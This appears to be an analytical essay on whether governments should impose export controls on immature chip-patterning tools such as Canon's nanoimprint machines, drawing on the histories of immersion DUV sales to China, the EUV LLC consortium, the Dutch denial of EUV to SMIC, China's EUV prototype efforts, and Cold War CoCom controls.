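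Nanoimprint might count as revolutionary in the Bucy report's terms, because it replaces a lens with a mould. But according to the report, nobody can predict revolutionary advances, and applied research matters less than manufacturing know-how. The report's advice also assumed that the United States had already made the advance. Nobody yet knows how to make AI processors by nanoimprint, so there is little finished know-how to guard. A government following the report would concentrate on guarding what Canon's engineers and customers learn about defects, templates and alignment, as they learn it.

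David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can easily change its course but doesn't know what effects the technology will have. Once the effects are clear, industries have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about how societies govern their own technologies, but the same problem applies to export controls. In a 2023 University of Maryland study, *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues find that technologies in early development are hard to monitor but otherwise easier to control than widely sold ones. They add that uncertainty about what will work makes it harder for governments and companies to agree on a control.

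Collingridge's dilemma is as much a warning that early decisions are badly informed as it is an argument for acting early. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For an immature patterning tool, that favours a licence requirement, which officials can tighten or drop, over a ban written into law.

### Can a government take back a tool it has let go?

Bucy's task force called releasing know-how "an irreversible decision", since the receiver keeps the skill and builds on it. Selling machines is easier to reverse because they need parts and service. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML's scanners need the company's maintenance about every six months, and CNAS predicts that without that maintenance, China's immersion fleet would degrade significantly within a year.

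A nanoimprint machine depends even more on its suppliers, because its templates wear out within hours or days. Governments could therefore let Canon sell machines now and cut off templates and servicing if buyers started using the machines to make advanced chips. This is a serious objection to the first premise, although it would be weaker if China learned to make good templates itself.

One reply is that leaving machines in China without service has its own dangers. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years in the field, estimates in *Lithography War* that China has 350 advanced immersion scanners worth more than $25 billion. If ASML had to stop servicing them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the work, study the machines part by part and collect the data they produce. CNAS expects that withdrawing service would instead force China's few lithography engineers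 to choose between repairing old scanners and developing new ones.

Output could fall even as the engineers learn. The Defense Science Board task force found that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to design and manufacture it, which suggests they would learn fairly little. Whichever side is right about immersion scanners, the dispute supports controlling a new tool early, because it cannot arise if China has no machines. A government that plans to sell first and withdraw later also has to accept that engineers need only one machine to take apart.

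### What each sale teaches

Bucy's task force described the most effective technology transfers as repeated exchanges, often lasting several years, in which the receiver asks for specific information, applies it, finds something new and asks again. Toolmakers and their customers have a similar relationship, since the toolmaker's engineers keep returning to the factory to adjust and repair the machine. Such transfers work best when the receiver has a clear goal, money, competent people and good local suppliers. China's chipmakers have the first three, and their supplier base is growing.

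McGuire says that toolmakers from allied countries keep staff at advanced Chinese factories, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that this helps the factories maintain and upgrade production. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report on sales to China by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes how the toolmakers' knowledge could reach a competitor. ASML helps maintain the equipment of chipmakers in Huawei's network, and these chipmakers work closely with an affiliate, SiCarrier, that competes with ASML. The committee did not show that any secrets had passed this way. A customer would have more to learn from a young tool, because it would be helping to solve problems that the toolmaker had not yet solved.

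@lithos_graphein argues that ASML gains more than the buyer when it sells scanners to China. Scanners in a factory produce data that the factory cannot see, and ASML uses it to improve its machines. Sales also deprive Chinese toolmakers of customers. @lithos_graphein says Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still cannot get them into advanced factories, so a Chinese newcomer would have no chance as long as ASML could keep selling some machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has likewise said that limiting sales would make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), but his company has a great deal of revenue at stake.

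CNAS replies that China has been trying to replace foreign chip technology for more than a decade and that new restrictions will not change its goal. It notes that SMIC is reportedly testing an immersion scanner from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng. The tests came soon after Chinese buyers had taken record numbers of ASML machines, so plentiful imports did not prevent them. @lithos_graphein could still be right, since a trial is a long way from mass production and the threat of further controls may have encouraged it. The evidence on how much controls speed up domestic development is covered in a later section.

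The argument for selling is weaker for nanoimprint than for immersion scanners. Nikon struggles because chipmakers have built their processes around ASML's machines. No nanoimprint toolmaker has that position in advanced chips, so a Chinese customer could learn from Canon for a few years and then move to Prinano at modest cost.

### Immersion DUV and the price of acting late

In 2021 Khan estimated that a control on tools for chips of 45 nanometres or finer would affect $9.6 billion of Chinese spending on equipment. The figure fell to $7.5 billion at 28 nanometres and $1.1 billion at 16. It was zero at 5 nanometres because China had no factories at that level. Toolmakers would therefore lose no current sales from a control at 5 nanometres, though Khan warned that it might do too little to limit China's capacity.

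Khan urged the Netherlands and Japan to control immersion scanners as well, before Chinese purchases surged. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models for all of China. The older NXT:1980i needed a licence only for sale to certain advanced factories. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Orders for two of the restricted models fell to zero. The American Enterprise Institute dates the wider Dutch controls to September 2024 and says the delay gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile.

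CNAS reports that 70 percent of ASML's immersion systems went to Chinese entities in 2024. It does not give a basis for the figure, but the House committee has the same number in a table that counts machines:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (no water film) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

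Other evidence supports the count. ASML shipped 129 immersion systems in 2024, and 70 percent of that is about 90 machines. The American Enterprise Institute values them at $5 billion to $7 billion. McGuire also puts the number at 90, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

The figure is correct as a share of machines, but it overstates how much ASML depended on China. China accounted for 36 percent of the company's sales revenue in 2024, because its most expensive machines, the EUV scanners, all went elsewhere. The committee's table is also labeled as sales to China, whereas CNAS refers to Chinese entities. According to Khan, foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of China's chipmaking capacity around 2020, so if the table includes their factories, the share sold to Chinese-owned buyers was lower. Sales in 2024 were also unusual because buyers were stocking up before further controls.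 Stanciuc, citing Politico, puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at nearly a third.

A control is hard to impose even when China provides only a third of a toolmaker's revenue. The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson has called controls that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The House committee says toolmakers' reliance on Chinese orders lets Beijing threaten their short-term growth while it pays Chinese firms to replace them. Nanoimprint tools bring in no comparable revenue from China that a control would put at risk.

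The roughly 90 machines bought in 2024 are already in China, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that they could support several million wafers of 7-nanometre-class chips. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, or about 275 an hour without stopping. But even a fraction of that output would be a large gain from a gap in the rules.

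Immersion scanners are still an imperfect precedent for nanoimprint. SMIC was already using them for 40-nanometre chips when Khan wrote, and officials could find out what the scanners did. The governments were late because they disagreed about how far to go and because they restricted sales to individual buyers instead of to all of China. The case therefore shows the harm in waiting after a tool has proved itself, but not that governments should have restricted it before then.

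Chipmakers were already adopting EUV machines when China was denied them in 2019, so the denial does not show the value of acting before a tool matures. Ball praises it as "wise and forward-looking" because few people outside the industry then knew about the machines. The Dutch government did act before ASML had any Chinese EUV revenue to lose. The contrast between EUV and immersion suggests that the best time to impose controls may be after a tool's first successful factory use and before large Chinese orders.

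With nanoimprint, officials may be able to wait for the results of Kioxia's tests and still act before much revenue is at stake. The argument against waiting is that Chinese customers could gain know-how in the meantime. The case for acting now therefore depends more on the first two premises than on the cost to Canon.

A control also costs little only if every supplier's government adopts it too. Ball describes current policy on chipmaking equipment as the worst of both worlds, because American firms lose sales while foreign competitors fill the orders. According to the House committee, the three big American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies already under US restrictions, while ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion and Japan's Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion.

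### Would an alternative devalue the EUV ban?

According to McGuire, the ban on EUV and the other equipment controls protect an American lead in AI chips. In late 2025, China's best AI chips had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American ones. If Huawei and Nvidia keep to their published plans, that would fall to 4 percent by the end of 2027, because China would probably still rely on 7-nanometre production. A new patterning method could narrow the gap if it let Chinese factories move beyond 7 nanometres at a tolerable cost.

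A new patterning tool would not have to be as good as EUV to be useful to China. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, by exposing the same layer several times on immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute reports estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, with as few as 20 percent of chips usable. SMIC and Huawei have accepted losses that would make a company competing for ordinary customers give up. According to CNAS, China can also use many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones, because it is adding power plants fast enough to run them.

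Nanoimprint would weaken the EUV ban if it worked better than repeated immersion exposures on even a few difficult layers, at a price the Chinese state was willing to pay. Western chipmakers have stricter requirements, so their rejection of it would be poor evidence that China could not use it. This is the best reason to consider restricting nanoimprint before it meets commercial standards.

The obvious objection is that nobody has shown nanoimprint can do this for processors. Liu notes that its volumes, yields and use outside optical chips are all debated. Patterning is also only one of China's obstacles. McGuire attributes China's difficulty at 5 nanometres to its lack of advanced American etching and deposition machines as well as EUV. The American Enterprise Institute adds memory and packaging (assembling chips into a finished AI module) as separate obstacles. A working imprint machine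 would make the EUV ban less valuable but would not remove these other limits.

Khan gives some reason to treat patterning tools as the most important chipmaking tools. Lithography tools are closely tied to a particular generation of chips, and a factory that cannot get them has no reason to buy the other equipment for that generation. Khan warned that if China advanced in lithography, it could import the rest and build new factories. The United States and its allies have since restricted many of those other tools, so the danger is smaller than it was in 2021, but the restrictions still have gaps.

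McGuire argues that the stakes justify very little tolerance for failure. He was referring to chipmaking tools in general, most of which are already in use. If officials applied the same reasoning to immature tools without considering how likely each was to succeed, they could justify restricting almost any laboratory method.

### Dead ends, signals and long lists

Most of the methods engineers once expected to replace optical lithography failed, including the X-ray printing that IBM and NTT tried in the 1980s. A government that restricts every candidate will therefore mostly restrict technologies that fail. Gallagher and colleagues found a similar problem when they assessed five emerging technologies, none of them a patterning method. They judged that governments could restrict quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation for a while, but that the security risks were not clear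 enough to win support for controls. Only hypersonic technology seemed both feasible and desirable to control, and only to limit how many countries acquired it. Atom-beam lithography resembles the quantum technologies. It is easy to restrict because few groups can do it, but its use in chipmaking is speculative. The risk from nanoimprint is clearer because memory makers are already testing production machines.

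Supporters of early control can answer that restricting a tool that would fail anyway does little harm, since nobody wants to buy it. Few sales would be lost, but a control can also hinder research or, by removing an early customer, help cause a promising tool to fail.

It may be better to restrict tools according to what they can do. The American Enterprise Institute proposes this for DUV scanners, using measurable properties such as overlay, wavelength and lens aperture, so that officials need not rely on what the buyer says it will make. For immature tools, a threshold based on performance in volume production would not restrict dead-end technologies, because they would never reach it. The current nanoimprint entries are based only on feature size and overlay, not on performance in volume production.

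Officials could add throughput and defect rates to the test, but defect rates depend partly on the customer's own process, so the toolmaker and the regulator might reasonably disagree about them. A machine would also reach the threshold only after years of work with its early customers. If those customers were Chinese, they would already have much of the knowledge the control was meant to protect.

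Another objection is that listing a technology reveals to a rival what other governments think is important. The Defense Science Board task force observed that sales brochures and trade shows transfer little know-how but help a follower concentrate its money on the approaches that work. A control list could provide the same guidance. It can reveal little more about nanoimprint, because the Wassenaar entry is public, Canon advertises the machine, and China has its own toolmaker, Prinano. The objection is stronger for atom beams and hydrogen depassivation, which are not named in any entry. Chinese scientists can already read the published research on both, but a new entry would show the officials who fund them that Washington takes the methods seriously.

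The last objection is that officials enforce long lists badly. Bucy's task force complained in 1976 that the American list was "still too long" after three years of cuts. The licensing office received more than 200 applications a day and spent so much time on ordinary product sales that it had little left for transfers of know-how. Long lists can also drive customers away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, a later National Academy of Sciences panel found that foreign buyers were turning to other sources, partly because they no longer saw the United States as a reliable supplier.

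Adding a tool or a company to a control list does not ensure that officials will refuse export licences, either. The United States placed SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and officials approved 110 and denied 22. Another toolmaker applied for 66, and officials approved 39 and denied 5. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which published these figures, notes that the licensing policy was permissive by design and that the exports were very likely not advanced equipment. Even so, listing an immature tool would achieve little if officials handled applications as permissively. Khan recommended in 2021 that officials refuse licences by default when the buyer is a Chinese chip factory.

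McGuire answers the enforcement objection by recommending more money for enforcement and countrywide controls, which are easier to run than lists of named companies. Experience with immersion scanners supports the case for countrywide controls. In 2021 Khan saw little risk that a Chinese buyer would transfer a tool to a more advanced factory, because the machines are room-sized, fragile and usually need the maker's help to install. But in 2025 Ball told Congress that Chinese firms had bought immersion scanners for older chips and then stockpiled them or moved them to advanced production. A countrywide control prevents this by blocking the original sale.

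Nanoimprint machines suit such a control well because they are large and Canon sells very few, so officials could track every one. The polymers used in self-assembly are much harder to track. So is knowledge of how to reduce template defects, which engineers can take abroad in a file or in their heads.

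## Did denying EUV and earlier patterning tools keep others from building them?

Governments have tried at least three times to deny a rival advanced patterning tools, and each time the rival stayed behind. During the Cold War, Western governments denied the Soviet bloc most of the equipment used to make chips. In the 1990s, the United States kept Nikon and Canon out of its EUV research programme. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. But most companies that faced no such barrier also failed to build these machines, so the denials cannot explain the whole lag. The denials did much more to stop countries from using advanced tools than from building their own.

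### Nikon, Canon and the American EUV consortium

Much of the early American research on EUV took place at three US Department of Energy laboratories, where it grew out of work on missile defence. The department ended its funding in the mid-1990s, and Congress declined to support the programme, as Semiconductor Digest reported. To keep the research teams together, Intel set up a consortium, EUV LLC, with the chipmakers Motorola and AMD in 1997. The companies agreed to pay the laboratories $250 million and received rights to the resulting inventions.

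EUV was then at least as uncertain as nanoimprint is today. VerWey notes that in 1997 an industry task force ranked it fourth among the candidates to succeed optical lithography, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. The decision about who could use the research is therefore the closest historical parallel to a preemptive control. Officials refused access to patents and know-how, since there was no machine to export yet.

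Intel makes chips, not scanners, so the consortium needed a toolmaker to turn the research into a product. Nikon was the obvious choice because it had half the world market for steppers, the main lithography machines of the time. Canon had 29 percent, ASML 10 percent and the American firms less than 10 percent combined. These figures come from *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for Congress (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998).

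At the time, the consortium was negotiating a licence with Nikon. Critics said that taxpayers had paid for the original research and that Nikon might use it to drive the American toolmakers out of business. Supporters replied that the companies were now paying for the work and could choose the best toolmaker, and that the law did not exclude foreign firms. The law directed the laboratories to prefer partners that would manufacture in the United States and to consider whether a foreign firm's government gave American companies similar opportunities.

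The critics won. The Commerce Department invited companies to discuss an American consortium for the next generation of steppers. Under Secretary William Reinsch, who ran the office that later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the consortium could help the country "regain leadership in international markets". The government's agreement with EUV LLC also contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, and officials would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese toolmakers. Their main worry was market share. Japan was a military ally, and nobody was trying to keep it from making advanced chips.

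Intel then pushed to admit ASML, which joined the EUV-LLC in June 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999). Some American officials objected to this too. According to VerWey, ASML had to promise to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the components for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what it learned in a parallel European programme.

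Japan had its own EUV research to rely on. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at NTT, had presented an image made with EUV light in 1986, to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe it. In 1998 ASET, a Japanese research association, began a nine-year EUV programme with ten chipmakers and two toolmakers. Kinoshita coordinated the programme, and the Japanese government helped pay for it. In 2002 ASET reported an early prototype, and Japanese firms set up a second body, EUVA, in which Nikon and Canon worked mainly on the optics and the scanner. Nonetheless, by 2003 observers were describing Japan's effort as an attempt to catch up.

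The exclusion was also far from complete. Researchers from all three regions met at a yearly workshop from 1999, and ASET and EUV LLC moved towards closer technical exchange in 2001. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep the company committed to EUV. ASML delivered its first prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006. A year later, Nikon reported that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. By these dates, Nikon was only about a year behind ASML.

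Then the Japanese firms gave up as costs rose, Canon in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Toolmakers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine in 2001, but the preproduction machine that ASML shipped in 2010 cost $120 million. ASML was also running short of money, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed about $6 billion to it in return for shares and further development. Intel had spent far less on Nikon's bonds.

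Japan's lag came partly from its companies' own choices. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography and did not stop until 2001. Nikon pursued electron-beam projection alongside EUV until 2005, four years after ASML had closed its own electron-beam venture. Membership of EUV LLC also brought ASML closer to the American laboratories and to Intel, which was spending more on EUV than anyone. A former head of the consortium wrote that the refusal to license Japanese firms "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment". That person knew the programme from the inside, but also had reason to resent a decision that limited the consortium's choice of toolmaker. The exclusion probably hurt Nikon and Canon but was not enough to stop them, since Nikon managed to build machines and withdrew because of the cost.

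Denying the technology did not save the American toolmakers either. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, which VerWey describes as the last American supplier of lithography tools. Japanese companies entered other parts of the EUV industry. AGC and Hoya make mask blanks, Lasertec makes inspection machines, and several others supply resist.

The lasting result was a single supplier of EUV scanners. This later made it easier to exclude China, because the United States had to persuade only the Dutch government. If there had also been a Japanese supplier, it would have needed Tokyo's agreement too. Nobody in Washington was planning for that in 1998, so the case is weak evidence that officials can create a chokepoint on purpose. Canon pursued nanoimprint as another way to pattern fine features. It had been researching the technology since 2004 and began joint development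 with Molecular Imprints in 2009, the year it left EUV.

### The licence for SMIC's machine

China's exclusion came later in the technology's life. The Wassenaar list covers scanners that use light below a set wavelength, and EUV is far below it, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to China well before chipmakers were using EUV in volume. The Dutch government initially granted one for a machine that SMIC had ordered. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales in 2018.

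Washington had little legal power over ASML's EUV machine. Under the rule that American officials considered using, they could require an American export licence only if American parts made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, and a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that they did not. ASML had promised in 1999 to buy 55 percent of the components in the United States. That percentage and the audit's may not measure the same thing, but the 1999 condition evidently did not give Washington the legal control it needed.

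American officials therefore had to rely on persuasion. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited Washington in July 2019, they reportedly gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology. The Dutch government then declined to renew the licence. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

Denying China these tools clearly affected what its factories could make. People familiar with China's programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed its progress and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relied on DUV and that EUV remained essential for advanced chips. Huawei is trying to compensate with chip layouts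 that shorten the wiring and with faster links between processors.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that the ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. Fouquet has an interest in presenting ASML's machines as irreplaceable, though not in praising a ban that costs the company sales. The seven years since the denial are an upper limit on the delay so far, because SMIC would have needed time to learn to use the machine. Samsung received a preproduction system in 2010 and did not sell EUV-made chips until 2019, although SMIC would have received a much better machine.

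The denial also nearly came too late. The Dutch government had already approved the sale, and if the machine had been delivered sooner, SMIC would have had it to use and study.

### China's attempts to build an EUV machine

Chinese researchers were working on EUV before 2019. A national programme for chipmaking equipment, begun in 2008, supported EUV research at the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics. By 2017 the institute had printed 32-nanometre lines with EUV light in the laboratory. The work gave it useful experience with mirrors and resist, but by then ASML had been delivering EUV systems to chipmakers for seven years.

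China's effort grew much larger after the denial. Reuters attributes the prototype it reported in December 2025 to a six-year government initiative, which puts the start at about 2019. That year, China began offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The timing suggests that China was responding to the loss of SMIC's machine, but the United States also put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which alone gave China a strong reason to want its own tools.

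The prototype, in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a bus. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers on the project. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, did much of the crucial work. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks. The project obtained parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, and two of Reuters' sources said it also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

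By early 2025 the machine was producing EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. Its main weakness was its optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Fouquet dismissed the story in a May 2026 TechCrunch interview, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. Fouquet argued that engineers cannot copy a machine they do not have, and that ASML can account for every EUV system it has shipped. ASML has also kept its staff in China away from EUV training and documents. But Reuters described scavenged parts and people who had learned their trade elsewhere, not a complete ASML machine. One of them was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Fouquet's statement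 could therefore be true even if the prototype exists. However, Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the project has published measurements of the machine.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found in August that the prototype had still produced no chips and that nobody had confirmed earlier claims of trial production by Huawei in 2025. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source of 15 watts, far below the roughly 250 watts with which ASML's customers began mass production. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 percent domestic content and expects mass production in three to five years.

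Two Korean professors gave political reasons for publicising such an early result. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China might be trying to convince Washington that the restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded teams need to show results. Teams with these motives would advertise their successes, so public announcements probably do not understate what the companies behind them have achieved. The secret Shenzhen project, however, could be further ahead than anyone has announced.

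ASML's history gives a rough idea of how much work remains. The company told Reuters that it built its first prototype in 2001, but VerWey writes that ASML only assigned a small team that year and took five more years to finish a prototype system.

| Milestone | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 2001 or 2006 | 2025 |
| First test chips | 2008 | Official target 2028; insiders expect 2030 |
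| First preproduction machine at a chipmaker | 2010 | – |
| First consumer devices with EUV-made chips | 2019 | – |

On these dates, China reached the prototype stage 19 to 24 years after ASML. ASML then needed another 13 to 18 years to get EUV-made chips into consumer devices. At the same pace, China would reach that point between 2038 and 2043. A working chip in 2030 would fall well short of it, because ASML's own test chips came 11 years before its customers had EUV-made chips to sell.

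UBS analysts reached a similar result by comparing patents on lasers and light sources, though patents are a crude measure of progress on a secret project. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, they place China about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before mass production, and expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade.

China could well move faster than ASML did. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV source was technically feasible and only a matter of time, because China knows that commercial EUV works. ASML worked on EUV for years without that assurance, and in 2005 one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money printing wafers with it.

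Fouquet says that 80 percent of the EUV machine already existed in ASML's earlier products and that the company had to solve one great problem, the light, which took 20 years. Chinese toolmakers have to solve that problem while also developing the other 80 percent.

An early CSET essay said there was "little chance" of a Chinese EUV machine in the foreseeable future. It assumed that a Chinese firm would start from scratch, and it did not account for how much former ASML staff and second-hand parts would help. The forecast has held for production machines, but it now looks less certain.

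### What immersion scanners show about difficulty

Immersion DUV helps separate the effect of export controls from the difficulty of building the tools. Chinese chipmakers could buy immersion scanners from ASML for most of two decades before the Dutch restrictions of 2023, but China had no immersion scanner of its own in production during those years. It stayed about 20 years behind in building them, so the difficulty of lithography alone can cause a very long lag, even without export controls.

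Free access to imported immersion tools may have contributed to China's lag in immersion by leaving Chinese toolmakers without customers. Either way, that lag is a reason not to attribute all of China's lag in EUV to the 2019 decision.

That lag has begun to shrink since the restrictions. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai started mass-producing immersion scanners in July 2026. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expected to ship 130 in 2026. The Chinese machines perform worse and are less reliable, and some of their critical parts come from Japan.

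A month earlier, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had used ASML's history to predict commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year may not count as commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right. But UBS now expects high-volume production within two to five years, and the July news suggests that a follower can move faster than ASML did.

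China still needed foreign optics to build its own tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, citing the Financial Times, that the Yuliangsheng scanner SMIC is testing uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, somebody diverted the lenses or took them from other machines. Optics are also the weak point of the Shenzhen EUV prototype. In both projects, Chinese engineers worked around the lack of a complete foreign machine more easily than the lack of its best optics.

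### The Soviet bloc under CoCom

Western countries coordinated their Cold War export controls through a committee called CoCom, which operated from 1950 to 1994. Its members, eventually 17 countries including Japan, agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and its allies. The lists covered advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them. Most of this equipment was mature, since Western and Japanese factories were already using it.

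The Soviet bloc responded by building its own tools. The Soviet firm Planar, in Minsk, made optical lithography machines. The division of Germany had split the optics company Carl Zeiss in two. The western part now supplies ASML, while the eastern part, Carl Zeiss Jena, built steppers and the ZBA series of electron-beam writers, which Soviet mask shops used. Zeiss Jena's electron-beam business outlived East Germany, and today's Vistec descends from it.

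These machines did not let the bloc catch up in chips. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller cites a 1980s CIA assessment that the Soviet Union regularly copied American microprocessors, but about five years late. East Germany began a large microelectronics programme in 1977 and presented a sample of a one-megabit memory chip in September 1988, when Japanese companies had already been selling such chips for two or three years.

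The sample makes the lag look shorter than it was, because East Germany never produced the chip in large numbers before the state collapsed. In October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the country's chief planner, told the leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed more than 3 billion marks in subsidies a year.

East Germany often got around the embargo. Its intelligence service and a secretive trading organisation bought restricted equipment through intermediaries, and Toshiba secretly supplied technology for an earlier memory chip. Kristie Macrakis describes this effort in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008) and argues that successful espionage did not bring East Germany technological success. Stolen designs arrived late, and the secrecy around them kept engineers from learning from one another.

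Miller puts much of the blame on the Soviet system. In the 1960s the minister in charge, Alexander Shokin, told engineers to copy an American chip exactly, and a country that copies each generation only after it appears will always be behind. The Soviet Union also lacked a large consumer market to pay for improvements and an international network of suppliers. Export controls contributed to the isolation from suppliers, but they did not cause the decision to copy or the lack of a large consumer market. On this account, CoCom further weakened an industry that was already weak. It is impossible to say how many of the five years CoCom was responsible for, because the bloc had the embargo and central planning at the same time.

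South Korea's experience suggests how much access to foreign tools helped. Samsung began making advanced memory chips in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron and equipment bought abroad, and about ten years later it was the world's largest maker of DRAM. Samsung could also sell to the whole world, an enormous advantage over East German factories, so CoCom does not explain the whole difference. But Samsung caught up without building a scanner, which East Germany could not do even with scanners of its own. A chipmaker gains more from buying good tools than from having a domestic industry that can make mediocre ones.

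### Would simpler machines be easier to build under a control?

In this history, controls had the strongest effect when they denied a working machine to a factory that was ready to use it. Controls on an immature tool cannot have that effect at first. Canon's machine does not yet make AI processors for anyone, so withholding it mainly deprives China of a chance to experiment. The control would begin to resemble the SMIC case only if Canon or one of its customers solved the defect problem. Its effect would then depend on how long a Chinese firm took to build a comparable machine.

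China would probably need less time to build a nanoimprint machine than an EUV machine. An EUV machine depends on thousands of suppliers, and the Chinese prototype has struggled most with the mirrors, which a nanoimprint machine does not need. Nanoimprint still requires precise stages and alignment sensors, but a country learning to build immersion scanners will acquire much of that skill anyway. China also already has makers of nanoimprint and electron-beam tools, so it would not have to create an industry from scratch if controls were imposed.

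Zeiss Jena's electron-beam writers are the closest historical example of a simpler patterning machine built under an embargo. Their success suggests that a determined country with a good instrument industry can build such machines without help. But East Germany could draw on a century of optical expertise in Jena, and mask writers never had to pattern wafers at high speed. The case is much weaker evidence about the multi-beam machines that would be needed to make chips in volume without a mask.

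A simple machine may also depend on a difficult process. Solving nanoimprint's remaining problems, defects and template wear, mostly takes know-how, and the Shenzhen project shows that a small group of experienced engineers can bring much of that know-how with them. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. A control on Canon's exports would not stop its retired engineers from taking jobs in China. Stopping them would require restricting people as well as goods.

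The Soviet experience is also a reason to doubt that a domestic patterning tool would soon produce competitive chips, because Zeiss Jena's customers had electron-beam writers but still lacked the rest of a modern factory. China is much better placed. James reports that its toolmakers have made large advances in etching and deposition while lithography has lagged, and its chipmakers already run 7-nanometre production. A working nanoimprint machine would therefore be more useful to China than the ZBA was to the Soviet bloc. China could also find out sooner whether the method works, because its engineers can test a home-made machine in factories that already do most of the other steps.

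## Do export controls speed up the target country's own development?

Export controls can speed up development in the target country, most likely at companies that make the denied product or its parts. Some studies find that companies that lose access do more research, while others find that they do less. Nearly all of this evidence concerns products that Chinese firms were already buying. An immature patterning tool has hardly any sales for a domestic rival to take over, so controlling it would probably spur less development.

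### What a domestic toolmaker gains and loses

A chipmaking tool improves through use. Its maker needs a factory that will run wafers on an unreliable machine, accept the losses and report what went wrong. A ban on exports of the better foreign machine gives the domestic toolmaker such a factory and gives the government a stronger reason to subsidise both.

Naura, China's largest chip equipment group, seems to have benefited from US export controls. A former employee quoted in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) said that factories such as SMIC's preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until US restrictions in 2023 left them no choice. The restrictions also stopped the American toolmaker Lam Research from servicing some of its machines in China. Naura developed replacements for the worn electrostatic chucks in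 those machines, which hold a wafer in place during processing.

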